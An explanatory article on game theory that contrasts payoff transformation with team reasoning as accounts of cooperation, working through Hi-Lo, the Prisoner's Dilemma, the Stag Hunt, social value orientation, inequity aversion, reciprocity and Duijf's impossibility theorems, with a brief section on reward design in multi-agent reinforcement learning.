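# Payoff transformation and agency transformation in models of cooperative agents

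## The games and the two ways of changing a player

Payoff transformation and agency transformation are two models of why people cooperate. In a payoff transformation, a person comes to care about somebody other than herself, or about fairness, and then decides on her own what would best serve what she cares about. An agency transformation changes the decision-maker. The person stops looking for her own best move and instead looks for the best joint plan for the group and does her share of it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study both models using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties' choices. The difference between the models is hard to state without a few terms from game theory.

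Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, define a game as any interaction in which two or more decision-makers choose between ways of acting, the outcome depends on all their choices, and each has consistent preferences among the outcomes. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in a game. The decision-makers are called players, and their possible ways of acting are called strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers more. Game theorists then make two assumptions. The first is that players are rational, meaning that each does the best she can according to her own preferences, given what she knows and believes. The second is that the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end.

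A game with two players and two strategies each has four possible outcomes, which fit in a two-by-two table. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice first. The cell where the row and column meet lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. Much of the argument over the two models depends on three such tables, and the numbers below come from *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008).

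### Three games

The simplest game is Hi-Lo. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced it in 1960, and Michael Bacharach, an Oxford economist who developed much of the theory of team reasoning, named it in the 1990s.

| Hi-Lo | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players gain only if they match, and both would rather match on Hi. Two people who have lost each other in a shopping mall play something like this game if there are two obvious meeting places and one is more convenient. *Why thinking as a team is more important than ever* (Papineau, 2020) retells Bacharach's football version. Harry Winks has the ball in midfield and can pass it down the left or the right channel for Harry Kane to run onto. The pass and the run have to happen at the same moment, and both players know the defender on the left is weaker. If a goal is twice as likely down the left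 as down the right, and impossible when the pass and the run go different ways, the table above describes their situation exactly.

A player's best reply is the strategy that earns her the most against what the other player does. In Hi-Lo the best reply to Hi is Hi (2 rather than 0) and the best reply to Lo is Lo (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are all best replies to one another, so no player can gain by switching alone. Both players choosing Hi is a Nash equilibrium, and both choosing Lo is one too, because a player who is sure her partner will choose Lo can only lose by choosing Hi. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, point out a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises and picks Hi one time in three. Against such a partner, Hi earns an average of 2 × 1/3 and Lo earns 1 × 2/3, which are equal, so neither player has a reason to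 change. Each player averages two thirds of a point, which is worse than matching on Lo every time.

Most people feel that something is wrong with (Lo, Lo), and Pareto dominance captures what it is. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one player is better off in it and no player is worse off. (Hi, Hi) Pareto-dominates (Lo, Lo) because both players are better off in it. When comparing two equilibria, writers often say "payoff dominance" instead. Pareto dominance does not imply that rational players will choose Hi, because it compares outcomes, while each player chooses only a row or a column and her payoff also depends on the other player's choice.

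The Prisoner's Dilemma is by far the best known of the three games. In the story that gave it its name, the police hold two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Cooperating here means cooperating with the other suspect by keeping quiet.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is the best reply to either move. Against a cooperator it earns 4 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant, meaning that it beats the player's other options, which is unrelated to Pareto dominance. Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 2 when both could have had 3. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, add a condition that most definitions of the game include, that joint cooperation must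 be better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited. The condition holds here, since 3 is more than the average of 4 and 1. They see the same structure in voting, giving to fund-raising appeals and cutting back on carbon fuels. They also report that when people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically between 40 and 50 per cent cooperate, although on the standard analysis nobody should.

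The Stag Hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau, who in 1755 imagined hunters who could bring down a stag only if they worked together, each of them tempted to go off after smaller game. (Rousseau's small game was a hare; other writers make it a rabbit.)

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Rabbit | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

These numbers come from the game theorist Robert Aumann. A lone rabbit hunter gets 8, while two rabbit hunters get 7 each. Colman and Gold suggest this may be because the two can end up chasing the same animal. Here nobody gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag, since each player gets 9 from hunting stag together and would get only 8 from hunting rabbit alone. Joint stag hunting is therefore an equilibrium, and it Pareto-dominates the other equilibrium, in which both hunt rabbit.

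Hunting stag is risky because a hunter who does it alone gets zero. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns 9p on average and hunting rabbit earns 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p is above 7/8. A hunter who is 80 per cent sure of her partner should still hunt rabbit, because 7.8 is more than 7.2. In Hi-Lo, Hi is the better choice whenever p, now the probability that the partner chooses Hi, is above one third. The Stag Hunt thus combines a coordination problem with risk, while Hi-Lo is almost purely a coordination problem, which is why such a trivial-looking game has received so much attention.

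Gold (2014) remarks in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that many real situations that people have analysed as Prisoner's Dilemmas are arguably better seen as Stag Hunts. It can be unclear which game people are in, partly because the numbers in a payoff table can measure two different things.

### Material payoffs and utilities

A material payoff is what a player receives in money, points, meat or years out of prison, leaving aside how she feels about what the others receive. A utility represents all her preferences, including those that come from her own gains, her affection for the other player, her dislike of unequal shares and her guilt at having let someone down. The payoffs of formal game theory are utilities, so the theory requires each player to maximise her own utility but, as Colman and colleagues stress, does not require her to be selfish.

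(Utilities also have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing about how the game works. A 2 for Winks and a 2 for Kane need not mean that the two are equally pleased.)

Suppose that the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in pounds, and that both players would feel so bad about taking £4 from a partner who had cooperated that the £4 would be worth only £2.50 to them. The other payoffs keep their full value. The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation, because the £3 from mutual cooperation is worth more than £2.50, while the best reply to defection is still defection. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma in pounds, but in utilities it is a Stag Hunt, with the payoffs in the same order and with mutual cooperation and mutual defection both equilibria. Social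 psychologists who work in interdependence theory call the table in pounds the given matrix and the table in utilities the effective matrix.

Gold and Sugden set out a strict argument that the economist Ken Binmore bases on this distinction. If the entries in a Prisoner's Dilemma are utilities, then the 4 and the 3 already mean that the player would choose to defect against a cooperator, and the 2 and the 1 mean that she would choose to defect against a defector, so she has nothing left to deliberate about. On this view, anyone who argues that rational players should cooperate has produced "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If real people cooperate, then somebody has mistaken material payoffs for utilities, and the entries in the table need to be replaced with the correct utilities.

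This is hard to fault as a point about what the word "payoff" means, but it creates a problem in practice because nobody can observe utilities directly. An experimenter controls only the money. Karpus and Gold note that anyone who runs these games for cash has to assume that the participants' real motives line up with the cash. An analyst who may adjust the numbers after every surprising result can also make almost any behaviour look rational, so an adjustment explains something only if it is plausible in its own right and holds up in other games. Gold and Sugden instead accept Binmore's view of rationality but question his unstated assumption that the one who chooses must be a single person.

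### Two ways to change the player

In the earlier example, Winks, in midfield, might also be able to shoot from a poor angle himself. If he cares only about his own tally of goals, he shoots. If he also cares about Kane's tally, or is uneasy about taking all the glory, he may do better to pass. This is payoff transformation, which replaces a player's material payoffs with numbers that reflect concern for other players, for fairness or for returning a kindness. It doesn't change how Winks reasons. He still asks "What should I do?", forms an expectation about where Kane will be, and looks for his best reply to it. A thoroughly generous Winks is as much an individual decision-maker as a thoroughly selfish one, though he maximises different payoffs.

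Without the option to shoot, Winks only has to choose between passing left and passing right. If he reasons as an individual, he should pass left if he expects Kane to run left, and right if he expects Kane to run right. Under an agency transformation, he instead asks "What should we do?" In Papineau's account, the pair has four joint options: pass left and run left, pass right and run right, and the two mismatches. Left and left is clearly the best, so Winks does his part by passing left. Bacharach and others call this team reasoning. It also introduces new payoffs, since the pair needs a ranking of outcomes to pursue, so Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, describe it as a change of both preferences and agency. But the new ranking belongs to the group, and the player uses it to compare whole combinations of actions rather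 than to compare her own actions one at a time against a guess about her partner.

It can be hard to tell payoff transformation from agency transformation by watching how people play. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, either concern for the partner or team reasoning can lead a player to cooperate. Hi-Lo distinguishes them better, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so giving weight to her partner's payoff leaves a player's payoffs unchanged.

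Papineau reports that many economists regard the move to "we" as a cheat. They argue that teams consist of individuals, so a team's decision must be a compound of individual decisions. He answers that a person consists of cells, and nobody thinks that a person's choices are compounds of choices made by her cells. This refutes the inference from parts to wholes, but it doesn't show that Winks and Kane, or anybody else, really reason as a team. Showing that requires evidence about how people decide, which is harder to get than a count of how many cooperate.

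### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward, that it receives as it acts in an environment. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, like a strategy in game theory. Its return is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and its expected return is the average of that total over chance outcomes. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its expected return. This is harder when several agents learn in one environment, because each agent's return also depends on the others' policies, which keep changing as they learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse in which a hundred robots fetch items for orders. The designer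 could reward each robot for the orders it completes, or use a common reward, in which all hundred receive the same reward whenever any one of them completes an order. Shaped rewards fall between these two, giving each robot its own reward plus an added term, such as a fraction of the others' rewards.

A designer who replaces individual rewards with a common one clearly changes the payoffs. Every robot now receives the same amount as every other robot in each outcome, as in Hi-Lo, where equal payoffs leave players who reason individually with no reason to pick Hi. It is less clear whether a shared or shaped reward changes only what the agents want or also which unit decides.

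## How payoff transformation works

The simplest payoff transformation is a weighted average of a player's own payoff and the other player's. Colman and colleagues trace it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who used it in 1881, and say that later game theorists rediscovered or adapted it. Psychologists reached a similar idea by asking what people want when their interests partly conflict. In 1949 Morton Deutsch distinguished between cooperative situations, in which people reach their goals together or not at all, and competitive ones, in which one person's success is another's failure. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock proposed that players in experimental games may be trying to maximise their own gain, the pair's total gain or their lead over the other player. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut made such motives part of interdependence theory, their 1978 account of how people in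 a relationship affect one another's outcomes.

### From the given matrix to a choice

Kelley and Thibaut start from the given matrix, whose entries need not be money. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) illustrates this matrix with a couple whose flat needs cleaning. Each cell lists the man's satisfaction rating first, then his partner's.

| Given matrix | She cleans | She does not |
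|---|---|---|
| He cleans | 3, 5 | −6, 3 |
| He does not | 8, 2 | −1, −5 |

He is better off not cleaning and she is better off cleaning, whatever the other does. If both act on these numbers, she cleans the flat alone.

Now suppose he minds cleaning less once he realises that it will make her happy, and that both of them like doing things together. Borden's effective matrix for the couple looks like this:

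| Effective matrix | She cleans | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans | 8, 8 | −5, 0 |
| He does not | 6, 1 | 1, −4 |

Cleaning is still her best reply to anything he does. His best reply now depends on what she does. He prefers to clean if she cleans (8 rather than 6) and not to clean if she doesn't (1 rather than −5). He can work out that she will clean, so he cleans too. Kelley and Thibaut also have an index of how far two people's interests agree, which runs from −1 for opposed interests to +1 for identical ones. For this couple it rises from 0.16 to 0.61.

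The transformation is complete before he chooses, and he then chooses just as a selfish player would. Borden describes the change in a couple as one from "I" to "we", but in this example the "we" applies only to what each partner wants, and each still decides alone whether to pick up a mop.

It isn't obvious that people go through these steps. Kelley thought they did, while Borden asks whether the given matrix is more than a useful device for researchers. A man who has lived with someone for ten years may never start by looking at the cleaning from a purely selfish point of view.

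Kelley and Thibaut's own list of transformations also goes beyond changes to payoffs. The example is what they call an outcome transformation, for which they describe four possible aims: to maximise the other person's outcomes, to maximise the joint outcome, to minimise the difference between the two people's outcomes, or to maximise that difference. A transpositional transformation changes who commits first. If he announces that he is going to clean, she can respond to a known action instead of a guess. In the Stag Hunt this would remove the risk, because a hunter who sees her partner commit to the stag gets 9 by joining in and 8 by leaving. It would not help cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish player who sees her partner cooperate still defects to get 4.

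A sequential transformation replaces single actions with rules for a series of occasions, such as taking turns. The new table lists these rules, and its entries are long-run average payoffs. On the couple's given matrix, taking turns would average 1 for him (halfway between −6 and 8) and 2.5 for her, so both would do better by always cleaning together. Transpositional and sequential transformations change the available strategies but not what each person cares about, so neither is a payoff transformation. Neither makes the couple the decision-maker either, though taking turns comes close, because the rule is of little use unless both follow it.

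### Social value orientation

Psychologists who study outcome transformations usually treat them as a trait, called social value orientation (SVO), that is stable across situations. Players of each standard type maximise a simple function of their own material payoff, x, and the other player's, y. Each type has a definite way of playing the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section.

| Orientation | Maximises | Play in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
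|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | x | Defect |
| Altruistic | y | Cooperate |
| Cooperative | x + y | Cooperate |
| Competitive | x − y | Defect |
| Egalitarian | −\|x − y\| | Do whatever the partner does |

In 1999 the psychologist Paul Van Lange combined these in an integrative model, in which a person maximises a·x + b·y − c·|x − y|. The weights a, b and c measure concern for oneself, for the other person and for equality. Van Lange proposed that people with a prosocial orientation care about both the joint outcome and equality, so b and c are both positive. But Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualists also demand equal outcomes when people depend on one another, which a person with c = 0 would have no reason to do.

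If c is zero, a single angle is enough to describe a person's preferences. On a graph with her own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, the angle gives the direction in which she would most like to move. It is 0 degrees for a pure individualist, 45 for someone who weights both payoffs equally, and 90 for an altruist. A competitor's angle is negative. The tangent of the angle is the weight on the other person's payoff divided by the weight on her own, so the respondent whom Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) use as an illustration, at 22.8 degrees, has a relative weight of 0.42.

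The most precise common way to measure the angle is a set of six choices that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, call the Slider Measure. They take the ideal allocations of an altruist (50 for herself, 100 for the other person), a prosocial (85 and 85), an individualist (100 and 50) and a competitor (85 and 15), and join each pair of these with a line. That makes six lines. A person picks her favourite point on each, and the researcher averages what she kept and what she gave:

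SVO angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

A consistent individualist keeps 92.5 on average. On one of the lines, her own payoff stays at 85 while the other person's runs from 15 to 85, so she has no reason to prefer one point to another. If she gives 85 there, the other person averages 55.8, and her angle is the arctangent of 5.8/42.5, or 7.82 degrees. If she gives 15, her angle is −7.82 degrees. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82, which is the score of a selfish person who gives the other person more when it doesn't reduce her own payoff.

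On the Slider Measure, the boundary between individualists and prosocials is 22.45 degrees, and the boundary between prosocials and altruists is 57.15 degrees. On average across this measure and two older ones, about 59 per cent of people were classified as prosocial and 35 per cent as individualistic. Of the 46 people who took the Slider Measure twice, a week apart, 41 were placed in the same category both times, a higher rate than for either of the older measures. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study, also found that the Slider Measure gave the most consistent results on a retest, but that it sorts random answers unevenly among the categories.

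The six choices can't reliably distinguish someone who always chooses equality, who scores 37.48 degrees, from someone who always chooses the largest total, who scores between 37.09 and 52.91. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate these two motives, in which a person has to give up some of the total to get an equal split. The angle is still a convenient single setting for how much an agent cares about others, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built it into the rewards of learning agents in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*.

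### Weighted payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma give a weight of 0.6 to their own payoff and 0.4 to their partner's. A player who defects against a cooperator used to get 4. She now gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 she gets from joint cooperation. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 she would get from defecting too. Colman and colleagues give the whole table:

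| Weighted payoffs | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Defect | 2.8, 2.2 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and joint cooperation is the only equilibrium.

Cooperating instead of defecting always lowers a player's material payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2. (Against a cooperator, her payoff drops from 4 to 3 and her partner's rises from 1 to 3; against a defector, hers drops from 2 to 1 and her partner's rises from 2 to 4.) If she gives weight w to her partner's payoff and 1 − w to her own, she prefers to cooperate when 2w is greater than 1 − w, that is, when w is above one third. Because this holds whatever her partner does, she doesn't need to predict her partner's choice, and the dilemma is solved about as completely as individual reasoning allows.

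The threshold for cooperation, a weight of one third on the partner's payoff and two thirds on the player's own, corresponds to an SVO angle of 26.6 degrees, whose tangent is one half. Crosetto and colleagues' respondent, at 22.8 degrees, is prosocial by Murphy and colleagues' boundaries but should still defect in this game. How prosocial a player must be to cooperate depends on the payoffs.

This simple result also depends on the payoffs. If the lone cooperator's payoff is 0 instead of 1 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating is better than defecting against a cooperator when w is above one quarter, but against a defector only when w is above one half. A player with the same weights as before, 0.6 and 0.4, gets 3 from joint cooperation and 2.4 from exploiting her partner, but only 1.6 from being exploited, compared with 2 from joint defection. The effective matrix is a Stag Hunt,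 so whether she should cooperate depends on what she expects her partner to do.

Murphy and colleagues tested whether their angle predicted behaviour by having 100 people complete the Slider Measure and then play an anonymous, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a chance of real money. People with larger angles cooperated more often, but the correlation was only 0.24. The correlation should have been much stronger if the angle measured people's weights exactly and they chose by those weights alone. Either the measure is noisy, or people care about something that a fixed weight on the partner's payoff leaves out.

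### Inequity aversion

Equality is an obvious candidate. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted one model to explain why people share fairly when two of them bargain, but look entirely selfish in competitive markets. They assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and that the rest are selfish. With two players, an inequity-averse person's utility is

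U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where α measures how much she dislikes being behind and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1 she would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they find very implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other player, and they think that some people are like this. With more than two players, each person compares herself with everyone else in turn and averages the penalties, but doesn't care about inequality among the others.

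When a player is ahead, the formula reduces to (1 − β)x + βy, the earlier weighted average with β as the weight on her partner's payoff, so she is generous. When she is behind, it becomes (1 + α)x − αy, which puts a negative weight on her partner's payoff and makes her competitive.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation and joint defection leave the players equal, so those payoffs stay at 3 and 2. Exploiting a cooperator gives 4 − 3β and being exploited gives 1 − 3α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the table becomes:

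| Inequity-averse payoffs | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.8 |
| Defect | 2.8, −0.5 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when 3 ≥ 4 − 3β, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium when β is at least one third, the same threshold as before. But defection is still the best reply to defection for any value of α, because a larger α only makes cooperating against a defector worse.

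Inequity aversion therefore turns this Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as guilt did in the earlier example. A player now has reason to cooperate only if she is confident enough that her partner will, and with the numbers in the table she must be at least 93 per cent sure. A stronger dislike of being ahead lowers this threshold, but it always stays above two thirds because α can't be smaller than β and β must be below 1.

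This fits Fehr and Schmidt's finding that in some public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone, one selfish player can lead all the others to pay nothing, even if they care a lot about equality.

The model does fit behaviour in at least one very different game, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount. An inequity-averse responder offered a share s below half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting. She rejects anything below 25 per cent if α = 0.5, and anything below about 44 per cent if α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt report that in experiments most offers are between 40 and 50 per cent, almost none are below 20 per cent, and responders often reject low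 offers.

### Reciprocity

An inequity-averse responder would reject a bad split whether it came from a proposer or a lottery, but many people would be more forgiving of a lottery than of a greedy proposer. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts by observing that people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, and that they do less of both when it costs them more. Kindness here depends on intentions, so a player's utility has to depend on her beliefs about the other player.

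Rabin shows that a new table of payoffs can't capture how a person's preferences depend on what they think another person intends. Two people want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers the boxing. Suppose he expects her to go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him there, she is just coordinating, and he would rather join her. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, she is giving up her own evening to spoil his, and he may be angry enough to go to the opera out of spite. In both cases she takes the same action and he chooses between the same two outcomes, but he ranks them in opposite ways, so no single pair of payoffs can represent his preferences.

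The part of Rabin's utility function that affects a player's choice is

own material payoff + (partner's kindness to her) × (her kindness to partner)

Each kindness term is the payoff a player gives the other minus a fair benchmark, divided by the difference between the most and the least she could have given. The benchmark is roughly halfway between those two amounts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can give a cooperating partner 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The benchmark is 2, so cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 2)/2 = ½ and defecting has a kindness of −½. Against a defector, she can give 4 or 2, and the kindness values are the same.

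A player who believes that both players expect cooperation gets 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 from cooperating and 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 from defecting, so she defects. If all the material payoffs fall to a quarter of their original size, the kindness terms stay the same because they are ratios. She then gets 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 from cooperating and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 from defecting, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium.

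In Rabin's model, joint defection is an equilibrium at any stakes. A player who expects an unkind partner gains from being unkind in return, because the product of two negative kindness values is positive. At low stakes, Rabin's players therefore have the same two equilibria as Fehr and Schmidt's, and each player still has to guess which one the other expects.

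## Why prosocial payoffs do not solve the Hi-Lo game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, caring about the partner matters because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2. In Hi-Lo, both players receive the same payoff in every cell, so neither can sacrifice anything for the other. A player who wants to do well herself and a player who only wants her partner to do well therefore prefer the same outcome.

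With the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 that made cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 if both choose Hi, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 if both choose Lo. A mismatch is still worth 0. These are the original payoffs, and Gold and Colman show that the same happens with any two weights that add up to one. Other weights multiply every payoff by a constant. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) works through the case where each player maximises the sum of the two payoffs. Every payoff doubles, but the game is otherwise the same. Inequality terms have no effect either, because the two players always receive equal payoffs.

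| What a player maximises | Both Hi | Both Lo | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, x | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner's payoff, y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6x + 0.4y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fehr and Schmidt's utility, any α and β | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x − y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −\|x − y\| | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A purely competitive or purely egalitarian player doesn't even mind whether the two of them match.

If each hunter in a Stag Hunt values the plain sum of both payoffs, each counts 18 when both hunt stag, 14 when both hunt rabbit, and 8 when they choose differently. Hunting stag is then the better choice if the chance that the partner hunts stag is above 3/8, compared with 7/8 for selfish hunters. This is an improvement, but both equilibria remain. Subtracting 8 from every payoff does not affect the choice. The result is a Hi-Lo game that pays 10 when both hunt stag, 6 when both hunt rabbit, and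 0 when they choose differently.

### A reason that waits for another reason

Suppose Winks cares only about Kane's success. If Kane is going to run right, the kindest pass is to the right. Winks's kindness gives him a reason to pass left only if he has a reason to expect Kane to run left. Kane, equally devoted to Winks, has a reason to run left only if he has a reason to expect the pass to go left. Winks can try to work out what Kane expects, but that depends on what Kane thinks Winks expects, and so on. Neither ever finds a reason that doesn't depend on the other already having one.

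Common knowledge that both players are rational doesn't stop the regress, because if each expects the other to choose Lo, choosing Lo is a best reply for both.

Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, explains that individual reasoning leaves out the comparison between (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo). An individual holds the other player's choice fixed and compares her own options, so she compares outcomes only within one row or column of the table. (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are diagonally opposite, and the choice between them is one that only the pair could make. Woodard adds that individual reasoning permits both Hi and Lo but doesn't determine which to choose.

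Gold and Colman report that virtually everybody chooses Hi in experiments. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) calls game theory's inability to justify that choice "a startling failure".

### Three impossibility theorems

The philosopher Hein Duijf generalized the argument in 2021. To remove the (Lo, Lo) equilibrium, a payoff transformation has to make a player prefer Hi when her partner chooses Lo, which means preferring an outcome where both get 0 to one where both get 1. Duijf proved that three broad families of transformation can't produce this preference while still supporting (Hi, Hi).

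His first theorem covers people who care about equality. It assumes only that when two outcomes both leave everyone equal, a player prefers the one in which everyone is materially better off. Fehr and Schmidt's model satisfies this condition. Every outcome in Hi-Lo leaves the players equal, and both are better off at (Lo, Lo) than at a mismatch, so neither wants to switch to Hi alone.

The second theorem covers social value orientations, with any weights on the two payoffs and with inequality terms if desired. Its proof takes a few lines:

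1. Let a player put weight a on her own payoff and b on her partner's. The two payoffs are always equal and the inequality terms are zero, so her utility is (a + b) times the common payoff.
2. That makes 2(a + b) at (Hi, Hi), a + b at (Lo, Lo), and 0 at a mismatch.
3. If (Hi, Hi) is an equilibrium, she can't gain by leaving it for a mismatch, so 2(a + b) is at least 0, and therefore a + b is at least 0.
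4. But then she can't gain by leaving (Lo, Lo) for a mismatch either. The same goes for her partner, so (Lo, Lo) is an equilibrium too.

The only way to remove the (Lo, Lo) equilibrium is to make a + b negative. But this makes a player spiteful enough to prefer a mismatch to any match, so it removes the (Hi, Hi) equilibrium too.

The third theorem concerns reciprocity. Rabin's kindness terms compare only the payoffs a player can give her partner while his choice stays fixed. If he is choosing Lo, the most she can give him is 1, which she does by choosing Lo. He then has no unkindness to punish, and if he wants to reward her, he is already giving her the most he can. The comparison leaves out (Hi, Hi), the outcome that would make Lo seem unkind, because both players would have to change their choices to reach it. Duijf's general condition covers any theory in which players compare an outcome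 only with those where at least one of them keeps her choice. If everyone does best at that outcome among those compared, nobody prefers to leave it.

The theorems show only that Lo remains a possible choice for prosocial players, not that they will choose it. They also leave open whether more unusual preferences could rule Lo out. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (2017) compares altruists with moralists, who give some weight to what their own payoff would be if everyone acted as they do. It shows that altruism can't eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games but that this kind of morality can. In Hi-Lo, a moralist whose partner chooses Lo gets 1 from choosing Lo. Choosing Hi gives her an actual payoff of 0 and an imagined payoff of 2, so she switches to Hi if she gives the imagined payoff a weight above one half. Her preference is no longer only about what people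 receive, since nobody receives the imagined 2. Duijf constructed another unusual transformation that rules out Lo, in which agents care about the group actions they take part in. He concluded that agents who solve Hi-Lo must care about more than equality and reciprocity, but he did not think the theorems required giving up individual decision-makers.

### Adding a rule, or a guess

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how to choose between equilibria changes the account of rationality rather than the payoffs. It adds a principle of payoff dominance, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everybody than all the others. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but only by stipulating it. Harsanyi and Selten adopted the principle reluctantly and regarded it as a stopgap, because it doesn't explain why a player who makes best replies should follow it.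 If she follows it because she expects her partner to, the regress starts again. Martin Hollis and Robert Sugden argued in 1993 that payoff dominance is a principle of rationality only for players who think of themselves as a team.

Harsanyi later gave up the payoff dominance principle for a different reason. Aumann had pointed out that in his Stag Hunt, each player wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do, because she then gets 9 rather than 0 if she hunts stag, and 8 rather than 7 if she hunts rabbit. The other hunter therefore learns nothing from her promise to hunt stag. This is a good argument against payoff dominance as a general rule, but it doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, where a player who plans to choose Lo wants her partner to choose Lo too and so has no motive to promise Hi.

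(Hi, Hi) also stands out, and people are good at coordinating on whatever stands out. This may well be right as psychology, but the philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that the fact that Hi stands out gives a player no reason to choose it unless she expects her partner to act on that fact.

According to Colman, a common first reaction is that a player should choose Hi because its best payoff is higher than Lo's and its worst payoff is the same. He tests this rule on a modified game. If both players choose Hi, each gets 6, and if both choose Lo, each gets 3. If the first chooses Hi and the second chooses Lo, the first gets 0 and the second gets 7. If the first chooses Lo and the second chooses Hi, both get 0. The second player does better with Lo whatever the first does, so the first should expect Lo and choose it too. But a first player following the rule would still choose Hi, because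 the rule ignores the second player's incentives.

A more serious proposal assigns a probability to the partner's choice. If a player has no idea what her partner will do, she might treat Hi and Lo as equally likely. Her expected payoff is then ½ × 2 = 1 from Hi and ½ × 1 = ½ from Lo, so she chooses Hi. Colman objects that any valid reasoning by one rational player is open to the other, a principle he calls the transparency of reason. Her partner can therefore work out that she will choose Hi, and he will reply with Hi for certain. This contradicts her assumption that he was equally likely to choose Lo.

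The reply shows that nobody can derive Hi from the standard assumptions in this way, but it does less to undermine the choice of Hi itself. When her partner follows her reasoning, he finds a reason to choose Hi, so her conclusion still holds even though her premise of even odds is false. She could treat the even odds as a first guess and then revise it. Gold and Colman accept that Hi is easy to explain once players no longer have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Theories such as cognitive hierarchy and Stackelberg reasoning explain it by changing what players assume about each other's thinking.

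But the conclusion then depends on the first guess. A player who starts by giving her partner a one in four chance of choosing Hi expects 0.5 from Hi and 0.75 from Lo, so she chooses Lo. A partner who follows her reasoning also chooses Lo, so this argument is just as self-confirming. A vaguer guess doesn't help, because a range such as one quarter to three quarters includes values on both sides of one third, where the better choice switches from Lo to Hi. Colman (2003), in *Beyond rationality*, also judges that interval beliefs don't solve the problem.

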